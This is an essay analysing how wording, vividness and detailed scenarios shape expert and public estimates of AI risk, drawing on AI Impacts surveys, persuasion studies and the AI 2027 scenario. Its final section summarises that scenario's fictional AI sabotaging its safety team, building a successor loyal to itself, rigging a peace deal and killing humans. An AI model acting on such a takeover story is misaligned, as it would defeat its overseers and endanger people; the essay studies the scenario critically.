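The groups had started with similar estimates, so a high starting point probably doesn't explain why the experts' estimates didn't rise. Their average fell because two of the ten chose a lower range. Kestin and Soares suggested that experts might have been more receptive to a counterargument, such as that language models trained on human writing may be better at understanding human values. But two people are too few to show that experts respond differently, and expertise was self-reported.

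Another problem with the familiarity ratings is that people gave them after the event. Someone who had just heard several surprising arguments might have concluded that they had known only "a little" beforehand. This would put people who changed their minds into the groups with lower familiarity ratings and exaggerate the trend.

There was also no control group. Some people change their answer when they see the same question twice, and an audience that has listened to a speaker for an hour may feel pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll. Soares co-wrote both the book and the study and gave the talk, while Kestin ran the discussion. They could have asked part of the audience to answer the second survey before the talk, or compared the event with a talk on another subject.

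Polls by the research group AI Impacts show why a control matters. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports polls in which Americans estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a severe loss of human power, read a short argument, and estimated it again. In the main poll, 20% raised their estimate and 15% lowered it, and arguments for AI risk raised the average by about 1.3 percentage points. As a control, one of the eleven arguments was only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. People rated it the third most compelling, and its effect on their estimates was not clearly different from the effects of the real arguments.

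The Harvard increase was larger than that, and nearly five times as many people moved up as down, so random inconsistency is unlikely to explain it, though social pressure could. Attendees were also unusual, since they had chosen to attend a talk with this title and already put the risk at about 50%. About 180 people attended, and 40 who answered the first survey did not answer the second. If people who disagreed with Soares were more likely to leave early, the remaining answers would make the talk look more persuasive than it was.

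### Familiarity and personal stories

Two larger trials help test whether familiarity reduces the effect of a story, although neither was about AI risk. In *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), some participants worked with an AI system to write a story about how an event would affect their own lives. The event was a long wait for a doctor after cuts to science funding in the first trial (1,007 participants) and a cyberattack on satellites in the second (894 participants). Others read a ready-made story on the same subject or used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

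In the science-funding trial, among people who had known little about the subject, the personal story increased support for funding by 0.32 standard deviations compared with reading the ready-made story, and by 0.21 compared with writing about something irrelevant. Among participants more familiar with the subject, both differences were close to zero.

Familiarity mattered less in the satellite trial. The personal story increased support for satellite security in both groups, and there was clear evidence of a larger effect on less familiar people only when the story was compared with irrelevant writing. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggested that people may have had more settled opinions about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite security. If so, a story can influence even people who know something about a subject, provided they haven't formed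 a firm opinion.

This fits the pattern at Harvard. Unlike Kestin and Soares, Ashkinaze and colleagues used control groups and asked about familiarity before presenting the stories. However, the "familiar" participants were ordinary people who rated their knowledge above 2 on a seven-point scale, not specialists. They also gave opinions about policy, which people can change without changing how likely they think the event is.

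If a vivid story has a smaller effect on people familiar with the topic, they may be less easily influenced by it, but they may also already know the facts in it. Learning from a story that card payments depend on satellites is a good reason to care more about satellite security, but the story gives no new reason to readers who already knew this.

### Why these studies cannot isolate vividness

Vivid information is concrete, emotional and easy to picture. Psychologists have disagreed about its effects for decades. Kisielius and Sternthal (1986), in *Examining the Vividness Controversy*, concluded that vividness often has no effect on people's attitudes, and that when it does, it can make a message either more or less persuasive.

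Field's texts differed in their authors, subjects and arguments as well as in vividness. If Aschenbrenner's readers had become much more worried than Russell's, the cause could have been his scenario or his predictions about how quickly AI will improve. At Harvard, everyone heard the same talk, arguments and counterarguments. Ashkinaze and colleagues compared whole packages and did not test which part of the personal story mattered.

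Earlier research on the public has the same problem. Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* describes surveys of 500 American and Dutch people who read a news article or watched a video about the danger of AI. Their average estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos had a larger effect than articles. But the videos were not filmed versions of the articles, and one video featured Stephen Hawking. The study also had no control group.

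*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* reports a study of 1,200 Americans that Johanna ran, with a control group, for an Oxford master's degree. A frightening article raised people's ratings of the risk more than a hopeful one did, although readers found the frightening article less credible. The hopeful article described promising ways to reduce the dangers, while the frightening one covered only the dangers, so readers of the hopeful article had a reason to think the risk was lower regardless of its tone.

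Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tried to hold style steady by using ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times*. Headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in one experiment and 0.25 in another. The consistent style makes it easier to compare one set of headlines with another, but the control group read no headlines, so comparisons with that group still combine the effects of content and style.

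In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) changed the wording of texts but kept the content the same. Some participants read that nobody fully understands how AI models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind the models. Across 718 people, such changes made little or no difference to opinions about AI. Another 97 people became more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing after reading articles about catastrophic risks.

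Hou and colleagues concluded that the substance of a text may matter more than its style. Their experiment is good evidence about humanlike wording but weaker evidence about vividness, because a reader can picture a model that "thinks" about as easily as one described in terms of its mechanisms. The articles on catastrophe contained both arguments and alarming language, and no participants read a plain version, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

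The Clearer Thinking survey comes closer to testing the effect of detail. About half the participants read only a one-sentence definition of each concern, and the others also read a longer description with examples. For superintelligence, for instance, the second group were asked to imagine a billion AIs working together, each smarter than any human. On a scale from 0 to 4, average concern was only 0.14 points higher among those who read the descriptions, and the difference was not statistically significant. The descriptions added information as well as vivid detail, so neither seems to have had much effect on these participants. Many of them were already concerned, though, and 74% said they had at least moderate knowledge of AI.

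### An experiment that could separate them

Research on conspiracy theories offers a model for these tests. In *Just the Facts* (2026), people talked with an AI system about a conspiracy theory they believed, and the experimenters removed one feature of the conversation at a time. The AI reduced belief about as much without an instruction to persuade as with one, but about 7 points less when it could not use facts. Removing the features separately allowed the experimenters to tell that facts contributed much more than an explicit attempt to persuade.

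An experiment on AI risk could use four versions of a text in which an AI system takes control of a country. Two versions would explain how this happened and two would not, with one plain and one vivid version in each pair. The plain explanation might be a numbered list of causes, while the vivid one would present the same causes in a story with people and places. The vivid version without an explanation would describe life after the takeover but give no reason to think it could happen.

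Suppose that readers then gave these average probabilities for such a takeover. The figures are invented.

| | Plain text | Vivid text |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 10% | 11% |
| Explanation | 14% | 18% |

Explaining the takeover plainly raises the estimate by 4 percentage points. Vivid detail raises it by 1 point without the explanation and by another 4 points with it. In this example, vividness mainly makes the explanation more persuasive. If only the explanation mattered, the two columns would be the same.

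To check that the two explanations contain the same information, other readers could list every claim in each one before the experiment, and the experimenters could rewrite the explanations until the lists matched. These readers should also rate how believable the explanations are, because concrete details can create doubt. In the science-funding trial, some participants objected that the 14-month wait for a doctor in their story was unrealistic.

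People may also remember a story better than a list, so the story could change more minds simply because readers retain more of its argument. To prevent this, participants could answer questions about the causes and reread the text until they answered every question correctly. Any remaining difference in how much the list and the story changed beliefs would then have to come from something else.

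Readers might also assume that someone chose the scenario because it was likely. The experimenters could tell them that a computer had picked it at random from a long list, much as Tversky and Koehler used telephone digits to rule out hints. They could also use several scenarios, including some in which AI turns out well, to test whether the result depends on one story or on a general tendency to report more worry.

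The participants should be AI researchers and professional forecasters, so recruiting enough of them would be difficult. To detect an average difference of 0.23 standard deviations between vivid and plain texts, the experiment would again need about 600 readers, 300 for each kind of text. About 220 would be enough if participants also gave an estimate a week earlier and it correlated at 0.8 with their later one. Recruiting 220 people would take about 2,700 invitations if they completed the experiment at the same rate as Field's survey. Testing whether vividness makes an explanation more persuasive would require four times as many people to detect a difference of the same size.

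Participants should also forecast some related questions that will be settled within a year, so that researchers can check whether the vivid texts made their forecasts less accurate. Everyone should answer in the same format, because people in the AI Impacts polls gave substantially lower probabilities when they chose from a set of ranges, even before they had read any argument.

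## AI researchers' forecasts and the wording of the question

The format of a question changes AI researchers' forecasts too. AI Impacts surveyed them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Katja Grace, who leads the series, and her colleagues randomly assign respondents to different wordings of nearly the same question. Some groups' forecasts differ by decades, far too much for chance to explain.

For the first two rounds, AI Impacts invited authors from NeurIPS and ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences. It added three more conferences and a journal for the third round, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). About 20,000 people were invited, and 2,778 of them (15%) answered. AI Impacts published the fourth round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. Portfolio,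 a Hungarian financial news site, reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that 19,874 invitations brought 2,052 replies (10%), and that AI Impacts then removed people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its names.

Response rates this low would bias the results if people who worry about AI were more likely to answer. Grace argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025, that any such bias had little influence on the results. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end of the survey. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5% for the chance that AI causes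 human extinction or something similar, the same as respondents overall.

This is good evidence that the 5% did not come from worried volunteers. It also means some answers came from people who had discussed the subject a few times at most. They had probably never settled on a number, so they had to work one out from whatever the question brought to mind.

### How AI Impacts calculates a date

AI Impacts asks about two milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) is the point at which machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply. Both definitions concern what machines could do, whether or not anyone uses them to do it.

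Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each person's three pairs, average all the curves, and report the year in which the average reaches 50%. The published dates are therefore not the median of what people wrote, and changes in the processing can move them even when the answers stay the same. Grace (2022) first gave 2059 as the HLMI date for that year's survey, and the team recalculated it as 2060 after improving its code and data cleaning. The table uses the recalculated date for 2022 and Portfolio's figures for 2024.

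| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | More than 60 years after HLMI |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

### Asking for a year or for a probability

Half the respondents answer in a "fixed-years" format, which for HLMI means giving the probability that it will be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. The other half answer in a "fixed-probabilities" format, giving the number of years until the chance reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. In 2023, the fixed-years group put a 50% chance of HLMI 34 years away, and the fixed-probabilities group put it 17 years away. The fixed-years format also produced later dates in previous rounds. Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate, so they weight them equally.

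The individual answers, which Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, tabulates, show the conflict without any curve fitting. These are the medians for HLMI in 2023:

| Fixed years: what is the chance within... | Median | Fixed probabilities: how long until the chance is... | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10% | 10% | 5 years |
| 20 years | 30% | 50% | 20 years |
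| 40 years | 50% | 90% | 50 years |

To see why these answers contradict each other, suppose five researchers say the chance of HLMI will reach 50% in 8, 12, 20, 35 and 60 years. The median is 20 years. The first three must each think the chance within 20 years is at least 50%, because the chance that something has happened by a certain date can't fall as the date gets later. If someone then asked all five for the chance within 20 years, the median would have to be at least 50%, but in the real survey it was 30%.

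Each respondent used only one format, so no individual made this mistake. But AI Impacts assigned the formats at random, so the two halves of the sample should have held about the same beliefs, and at least one format must have distorted their answers.

The gap is wider for some occupations. The median respondent who was given years and asked for probabilities put the chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043 at 50%. Of the respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years, about 85% said the chance would reach 50% by 2043.

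One possible cause is anchoring. The fixed-years format supplies the numbers 10, 20 and 40, and someone with no firm opinion might spread modest probabilities across them. Asking when the chance will reach 90% may also lead people to assume that HLMI will arrive and to think only about the date. On Koehler's account, that assumption alone would raise their confidence. Someone who suspects that HLMI will never arrive has no natural answer to a question about the 90% date. A few respondents wrote numbers so large that the mean answer to that question was about 457,000 years.

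AI Impacts could test the first explanation by offering some respondents 20, 40 and 80 years instead of 10, 20 and 40. If respondents give a different probability for 20 years when it is the first option, they are responding partly to the list. It could test the second explanation by letting respondents who are given fixed probabilities answer "never".

### Every task and every occupation

Changing "every task" to "every occupation" makes an even bigger difference. In 2024 the respondents' 50% date was 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for FAOL, 56 years later. An occupation is a complex task or a bundle of smaller ones, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. HLMI should therefore arrive no earlier than FAOL. The respondents put the more demanding milestone first, much as the forecasters in Istanbul gave a higher probability to an invasion and a diplomatic break together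 than to the break alone.

Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what causes the gap. One candidate they list is an instruction, given only before the HLMI questions, to assume that scientific activity continues without major negative disruption. Perhaps the people who judged FAOL were allowing for a war or some other collapse. Adamczewski's table puts the 20% date for FAOL at 2051, by which time the chance of HLMI is a little over 50%. If disruption alone explains the difference, the chance of avoiding it can be at most 0.2 ÷ 0.5, or 40%. Respondents would then have to see at least a 60% chance of a disaster by 2051 bad enough to prevent full automation. Some of them may, but it is hard to believe that the average researcher does.

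Respondents may also have understood the two definitions differently. They could have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not "tasks", or assumed that FAOL requires employers to adopt the machines, despite the instruction to ignore adoption. There is some evidence on the first possibility, because before judging FAOL, respondents named an occupation that they thought would be among the last to be automated. If they had seen physical work as the main obstacle, we would expect many of them to have named plumbers and builders. The most common category was computer and mathematical jobs, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77 and healthcare with 56, though some healthcare jobs do involve skilled manual work.

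Computer scientists expect computer and mathematical jobs to last the longest, and they may be right about how difficult their own work is. But the availability heuristic would produce the same ranking, because they know the hard parts of their own work better than those of other jobs and can easily recall times when a machine failed at them.

The definitions can also change in retelling. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cites the gap as a sign that expert surveys are sensitive to framing. But it describes HLMI as the ability to do most human professions as well as a typical person. That would be a much easier milestone than FAOL, so it would be reasonable to forecast an earlier date for it. If some respondents skimmed the definition and remembered something like this, that would explain part of the gap.

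The order of the questions is a more promising explanation. Before judging FAOL, people estimate when machines will replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that will last even longer. People who judge HLMI see no such examples. Each example is a way full automation could fail to happen, so the unpacking effect would make full automation seem less likely. Suppose someone finds the evidence equally strong for "all jobs automated by 2060" and "some jobs left", and so gives each a 50% chance. If thinking about surgeons and AI researchers triples the apparent support for "some jobs left", their estimate of the chance of full automation falls to 1/(1 + 3), or 25%.

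Some evidence suggests that people who forecast HLMI overlook the hardest tasks. In 2023, respondents thought it would take 27 years before AI could solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, but only 24 years before machines outperformed people at every task. The three-year difference could be noise, since only about 250 people judged each task. Still, the date for all tasks should be well after the dates for most single tasks, and here it is before the date for one of them. The instruction about disruption might contribute to this gap, but confusion between feasibility and adoption seems unlikely to, because both questions were about what AI could do.

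The two phrases may also call up different stories. "High-level machine intelligence" may remind people of a computer that suddenly surpasses its makers, as in many films, while "full automation of labor" may suggest a slow decline in employment, with a few professions lasting longer than the rest. This would be a case of the simulation heuristic, but the surveys did not measure what respondents pictured.

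An experiment could test whether the gap between forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) comes from the examples or the phrases. Two groups would forecast HLMI, one with the current question and one after naming the tasks that seem hardest for a machine. Two more would forecast FAOL, one with the questions about specific jobs and one without. All four would read the same instruction about disruption. If the examples cause the gap, naming hard tasks should make the HLMI date decades later, and removing the job questions should make the FAOL date earlier. If the phrases themselves matter, through their meaning or associations, the gap should remain when both milestones come with examples or both come without. A survey the size of the 2024 round could put almost 400 people in each group.

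Until someone does this, it isn't obvious which date to quote. Adamczewski thinks AI Impacts should combine the two milestones, because readers will remember only one number anyway. He checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that gave a date for either milestone. Six of these reported only HLMI, and one reported both. He gets a 50% chance by 2073 when he weights the two milestones equally and uses a median instead of the average. This date is a compromise between conflicting answers, and it may not match what any respondent believes.

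Individuals also disagree widely. In Adamczewski's combined analysis, a quarter of respondents gave less than a 1% chance of reaching the milestone by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%. For FAOL, the probabilities for 2080 and 2100 cluster near zero and near 100%, so the average is close to few respondents' answers. Yet when AI Impacts asked 671 people how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about HLMI, only 10% said "a lot".

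### Extinction with and without a named cause

The AI Impacts surveys also contain an accidental test of whether naming a cause makes a disaster seem more likely to AI researchers. Each respondent receives one of three questions, chosen at random, about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The broadest covers any such outcome caused by future AI advances, another covers outcomes caused by human inability to control advanced AI systems, and the third limits the broad question to the next 100 years.

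Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, since people could also use AI to kill each other deliberately. The question about losing control should therefore get an answer no higher than the broad question about extinction. But in both 2022 and 2023, the median answer was 10% for the question about losing control and 5% for the broad one.

This resembles the Istanbul result, but with AI researchers judging AI. The medians exaggerate the difference, though. Most people choose round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once slightly more than half the group answers 10% or higher. Across the four questions about extremely bad outcomes in 2023, the share of respondents who gave at least 10% ranged from 37.8% to 51.4%. In 2024 the median for the broad question also rose to 10%. Its mean was 18.3%, and the mean for all three versions combined was 18.2%. The narrower versions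 should have lowered the combined mean, but the two means were nearly equal. Any effect of naming the cause must therefore have been small by then, unless the 100-year limit lowered answers by about as much as naming the cause raised them.

A researcher who was thinking only of misuse may also have learned from the second question that a loss of control is another danger, and sensibly raised their estimate. Others may have read the question as asking how likely extinction would be if people could not control AI. A fairer test would mention the loss of control to both groups, then ask one about extinction from any cause and the other about extinction from that cause alone.

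Some AI researchers object to the extinction questions altogether. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted answering the 2023 survey, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He complained that it encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, refused to take part. He thought the questions were written from the perspective of people who expect a catastrophe, and noted that some required respondents to assume that HLMI will be built. He also doubted that most respondents analyse the risk carefully before answering.

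Van Erven's complaint is hard to address. If the question names no mechanism, respondents have to supply their own, and one may think of an engineered virus while another thinks of *The Terminator*. If the question does name one, the extra detail could make the outcome seem more likely. Grace replied to the critics that it is worth knowing whether most AI researchers consider the risk a concern. A rough answer may be enough for that purpose, but the difference between 5% and 10% matters a great deal in a cost-benefit calculation.

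### The jump after ChatGPT

Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved one year earlier, from 2061 to 2060. In the next survey it moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, and the date for full automation of labor (FAOL) moved 48 years earlier. Between the 2022 survey and the next one, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, other companies released rival chatbots, and thousands of people signed public letters about the dangers of AI.

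Differences in who answered and how they were asked do not explain the change. Grace and colleagues found that adding new conferences had no notable effect on opinions. Even the respondents given fixed years, who always give later dates, put HLMI 34 years away in 2023, compared with 37 years for both formats together in 2022. The plain medians for FAOL also fell. For the 2016 survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives medians of 50, 100 and 200 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. In 2023 they were 40, 70 and 100 years.

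ChatGPT could have shortened researchers' HLMI forecasts in two ways. It was new evidence about what machines can do, so a researcher who had not expected such a system until 2035 should have brought other dates forward too. It was also vivid and widely discussed for months, which may have made HLMI seem closer because researchers could now easily picture a machine that answers any question.

The record before 2022 gives some support to the second account. OpenAI had released GPT-3, an earlier language model, in 2020, and many machine-learning researchers knew what it could do. If they had been following the evidence closely, some of the change should have shown up in the 2022 survey, but the forecast date hardly moved until there was a product their relatives were using. They may have had good reason to wait, since GPT-3 made many more mistakes than that product, and it was not yet clear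 that larger models would correct them.

AI Impacts asked researchers about the same 32 tasks in 2022 and 2023, and their forecast dates moved only one year earlier on average, while the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier. Most of this difference is because HLMI was much further away. In 2022 researchers expected it in 38 years, and in 2023 they expected it in 24, a cut of 37%. For FAOL, the wait fell from 142 years to 93, a cut of 35%. A task that was 8 years off in 2022 and moved one year earlier would be 6 years off in 2023, a cut of 25%. These percentage changes are fairly similar, so they don't show that researchers' general impression of AI changed more than their view of particular abilities.

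The forecast dates also moved in different directions, earlier for twenty-one tasks and later for eleven. General excitement should have made nearly all of them earlier, whereas evidence about language models should affect tasks such as writing and programming more than tasks such as folding laundry. AI Impacts publishes its anonymous data, so someone could check this by asking people who have not seen the forecasts to rate how much ChatGPT revealed about each task and, separately, how strongly each task reminds them of ChatGPT. If the changes in dates follow the first rating more closely than the second, evidence is the better explanation.

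By December 2024, the HLMI date had moved another five years earlier and the FAOL date another 18. If excitement about ChatGPT had caused the first jump, the dates should have moved later again as ChatGPT became ordinary, much as the effect of a frightening film wears off. The further shift favours the explanation that researchers were responding to evidence, although new models kept appearing and each brought new attention.

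The surveys can't settle the matter because everyone had heard of ChatGPT. A better design would use the next major release. Researchers would give forecasts shortly before it and again afterwards, when a randomly chosen half would first be reminded of the most impressive demonstration. All of them would know about the release, so a difference between the halves would come from having the demonstration fresh in mind. The change shared by both halves would include the effect of whatever they had learned, but also any effect of vividness that doesn't depend on a reminder. To reduce that problem, the experimenters could ask some researchers to forecast from a table of the new model's test results before seeing it in action.

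### One in twenty or one in 15 million

The largest effect of wording on any of these questions was in the public's answers. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate forecasting records) estimated the chances of various disasters. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives a median chance of human extinction by 2100 of 6% among the specialists and 1% among the superforecasters.

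The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate was 5% for extinction and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, people from the same sample first saw ten examples of probabilities, many of them tiny, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning and a 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn becomes president of the United States. They then filled in the X in a "1-in-X" chance of extinction. The median answer was 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

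The estimate for extinction fell by a factor of 750,000, from 5% to 1 in 15 million. With a world population of 8 billion, expected deaths fell from 400 million to about 530. A government that believed the 5% estimate would spend almost anything to reduce the risk, but if it believed the lower one, it would reasonably spend the money on road safety instead.

The institute changed the format and the examples at once, so we can't tell which mattered. People usually hear percentages between about 5% and 95% for things like elections, and "one in a million" for lotteries, so the format alone could suggest how large an answer should be. The examples could also anchor people's answers. The median of 1 in 15 million is close to the odds given for a newborn becoming president, as if people had looked down the list and decided that extinction was slightly less likely than the rarest event on it.

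A reader of the institute's announcement proposed a way to separate the effect of the answer format from the effect of the examples. One group would see the rare events as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning, and answer in percentages. Another would see only fairly common events, such as 1 in 6 for rolling a five, and answer in odds. The second group should give the tiny estimates if the format matters most, and the first group should if the examples do.

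AI researchers may be less easily influenced. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, because the specialists mostly had opinions about these risks already and the superforecasters were more used to converting percentages into odds. But a much smaller effect could still be large. If the change of method divided a specialist's estimate by 1,000, an answer of 5% would become 1 in 20,000.

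Grace doubts that the result undermines the AI Impacts surveys. In the *FAQ* AI Impacts published in 2025, she points out that a person who means 0.0001%, but feels obliged to enter a whole number, would write 0% or 1%. Such a person seems unlikely to write 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and they probably didn't all mean tiny numbers.

These points count against the idea that respondents have a tiny probability in mind and express it badly. They are less convincing if respondents have no number in mind. Someone who feels only that extinction is "unlikely but possible" might write 5% on one form and 1 in a million on another, and neither answer would misstate a probability they already had in mind.

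Her other argument addresses this better. If thinking about rare events permanently lowered people's estimates, those who had thought most about AI should have come across such comparisons and ended up with low estimates. In the AI Impacts surveys, people who had thought a lot about the subject gave probabilities similar to or somewhat higher than everyone else's. But people who already consider the risk high have more reason to keep thinking about it, which could hide a drop in other people's estimates.

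Grace also wrote that, to her knowledge, researchers had observed the effect only once, and that even if it is real, the answers in odds may not be more accurate. The examples were mostly of one kind, and a list that included the chance of a world war or a severe pandemic in a given decade might have raised the answers again. In the AI Impacts polls, Americans gave lower probabilities when they chose from ranges, which is further evidence that format matters, but those polls did not repeat the test with odds and rare events.

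### Where availability could enter

People who give very different answers to nearly the same question are probably making up a number when they read it. A remembered film or recent news story could influence that number, but the differing answers don't show that one did. Availability cannot by itself explain either effect of the wording. The college graduates' estimates fell by a factor of hundreds of thousands when they answered in odds, though the story of how AI might cause extinction was no harder to imagine. HLMI is also equally easy to picture whether respondents fill in a year or a probability.

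A vivid story might change people's impression from "very unlikely" to "quite possible" before they look for a number. The format of the question would then determine whether "quite possible" becomes 5% or 1 in 100,000. To detect the story's influence, an experimenter would have to compare people who answer in the same format, because even a small difference in format could hide it. Asking people to rank risks would also help, for example by having them say whether extinction from AI is more or less likely than extinction from nuclear war. If a story about AI moves extinction from AI up the ranking in every format, the story has changed people's beliefs about AI and not just their use of numbers.

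Availability is more likely to play a part in the gap between the forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL), and in the higher estimate for extinction when the question mentions a loss of control, because in both cases the wording changes what respondents think about. But what the wording brings to mind may be relevant to the forecast. Surgeons, for example, may well be hard to replace, and researchers who remember this are better informed.

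Consistent answers would not rule out availability either. If researchers have all seen the same films and read the same alarming headlines, they could all overestimate a risk by the same amount under every wording AI Impacts has tried.

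## AI 2027, a detailed story offered as a forecast

The AI Impacts surveys ask researchers when advanced AI will arrive and leave them to imagine how. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes one route in detail, from the unreliable AI agents of mid-2025 to machines that surpass people at every mental task by the end of 2027. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that published the scenario. He wrote it with Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Eli Lifland, a top-ranked competitive forecaster. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote their drafts to make them more engaging.

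Kokotajlo and his co-authors began with the present, wrote down what they thought would happen in the next few months, and continued from there until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the result and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises that simulated the development of advanced AI and got feedback from more than 100 people.

The story follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. In early 2026 its AI systems speed up its algorithm research by 50%. A year later they have almost automated programming, and China steals a copy of the best system. OpenBrain's systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. By September 2027 a model called Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, but it has developed goals of its own, and the safety team finds signs that it is sabotaging their work. Someone leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*,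 and a committee of officials and executives has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

At this point readers choose between two endings. In the "race" ending, which the AI Futures Project wrote first, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on, and Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4 rather than to the company. By 2030 AIs control almost everything, and they kill nearly all humans with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer way of building AI, and humans stay in control.

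In episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Lifland said the authors added the second ending partly because a single ending might have made them look too certain. They had first tried to write a happy ending in which the world had plenty of time to make AI safe, but nothing they wrote seemed realistic. Lifland thought this failure was informative because it showed how much international politics would have to change. It may well show that, but someone who relies on the simulation heuristic will also think a good outcome unlikely simply because it is hard to write.

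### The most likely year and the median year

The title of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* looks like a prediction that superhuman AI will arrive in 2027. In a note added to the website in November 2025, the authors explained that 2027 was their mode, the single most likely year, and that their medians, the dates by which they gave it a 50% chance of having arrived, were later.

Suppose that a forecaster gives an event a 5% chance of happening in 2026, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028, 11% in 2029 and 9% in 2030, and spreads the rest thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the running total doesn't pass 50% until 2030, and the forecaster still sees a 77% chance that the event will happen after 2027 or never.

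The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) reports the actual median forecasts for when an AI will be at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental tasks. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. In a comment on the forum post *My AI Predictions for 2027*, one of the scenario's authors put the story at roughly the 80th percentile for speed, which means about a one-in-five chance of progress at least that fast.

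When Kokotajlo's median reached December 2030, several newspapers compared it with 2027 instead of with his earlier median, so they reported a longer delay than the actual shift of roughly two and a half years.

A story that follows the most likely development at every step can be too uneventful. Lifland gave the example of a shocking event with a 3% chance of happening in any month. Such a story would leave the event out every month, although the chance of at least one such shock in two years is 52% (1 − 0.97^24). The authors tried to avoid this, and Lifland thought they should probably have included more surprises, even though each one would have given critics something improbable to attack.

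*AI 2027* is not strictly the most likely path. For the big questions, such as whether the AIs would be misaligned (have goals that conflict with their makers'), the authors chose the answer they thought most likely. They then had to fill in details they knew were improbable. Lifland recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals the AIs develop.

### Ten steps at 80%

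The psychological objection to a scenario like this is that details make it more convincing while making it less likely to come true as written. The race ending has about ten main steps:

1. AI automates programming in early 2027.
2. China steals OpenBrain's model.
3. AI research then accelerates enough to produce superintelligence within a year.
4. Agent-4 turns against its makers.
5. The safety team finds evidence but no proof.
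6. Someone leaks the evidence.
7. The committee votes to continue.
8. Agent-4 builds a successor loyal to itself.
9. The United States and China accept a peace deal that their AIs have rigged.
10. The AIs release a biological weapon.

If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from those before it, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8^10, or about 11%. A reader who finds every step believable could easily estimate a much higher chance.

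Kokotajlo acknowledged in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026) that a complete story is "way less likely to be true" than a few specific claims. But he said that writing one can show you that a possibility is more plausible than you thought, because when you work through it "each of these steps makes perfect sense". Kahneman and Tversky described much the same effect when explaining how the simulation heuristic misleads people, but Kokotajlo counts it as an advantage. He added that the exercise can also lower an estimate, when a writer finds plot holes they can't fix.

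Both could be right. A writer who discovers a route nobody had considered should raise the estimate. But ten steps can each make sense and still have only an 11% chance of all happening, so the writer can't judge how far to raise the estimate by how coherent the story feels.

Multiplying the probabilities of all the steps can also give an answer that is too low, because the ending doesn't need every step. The theft and the leak add pressure, but Agent-4 could take over without either. If only five of the ten steps are necessary, the chance rises to 0.8^5, or 33%. Other events could also replace a step. Lifland considers the biological weapon just one of many ways the story could end badly once everyone defers to misaligned AIs, so a calculation that requires this weapon leaves out the others.

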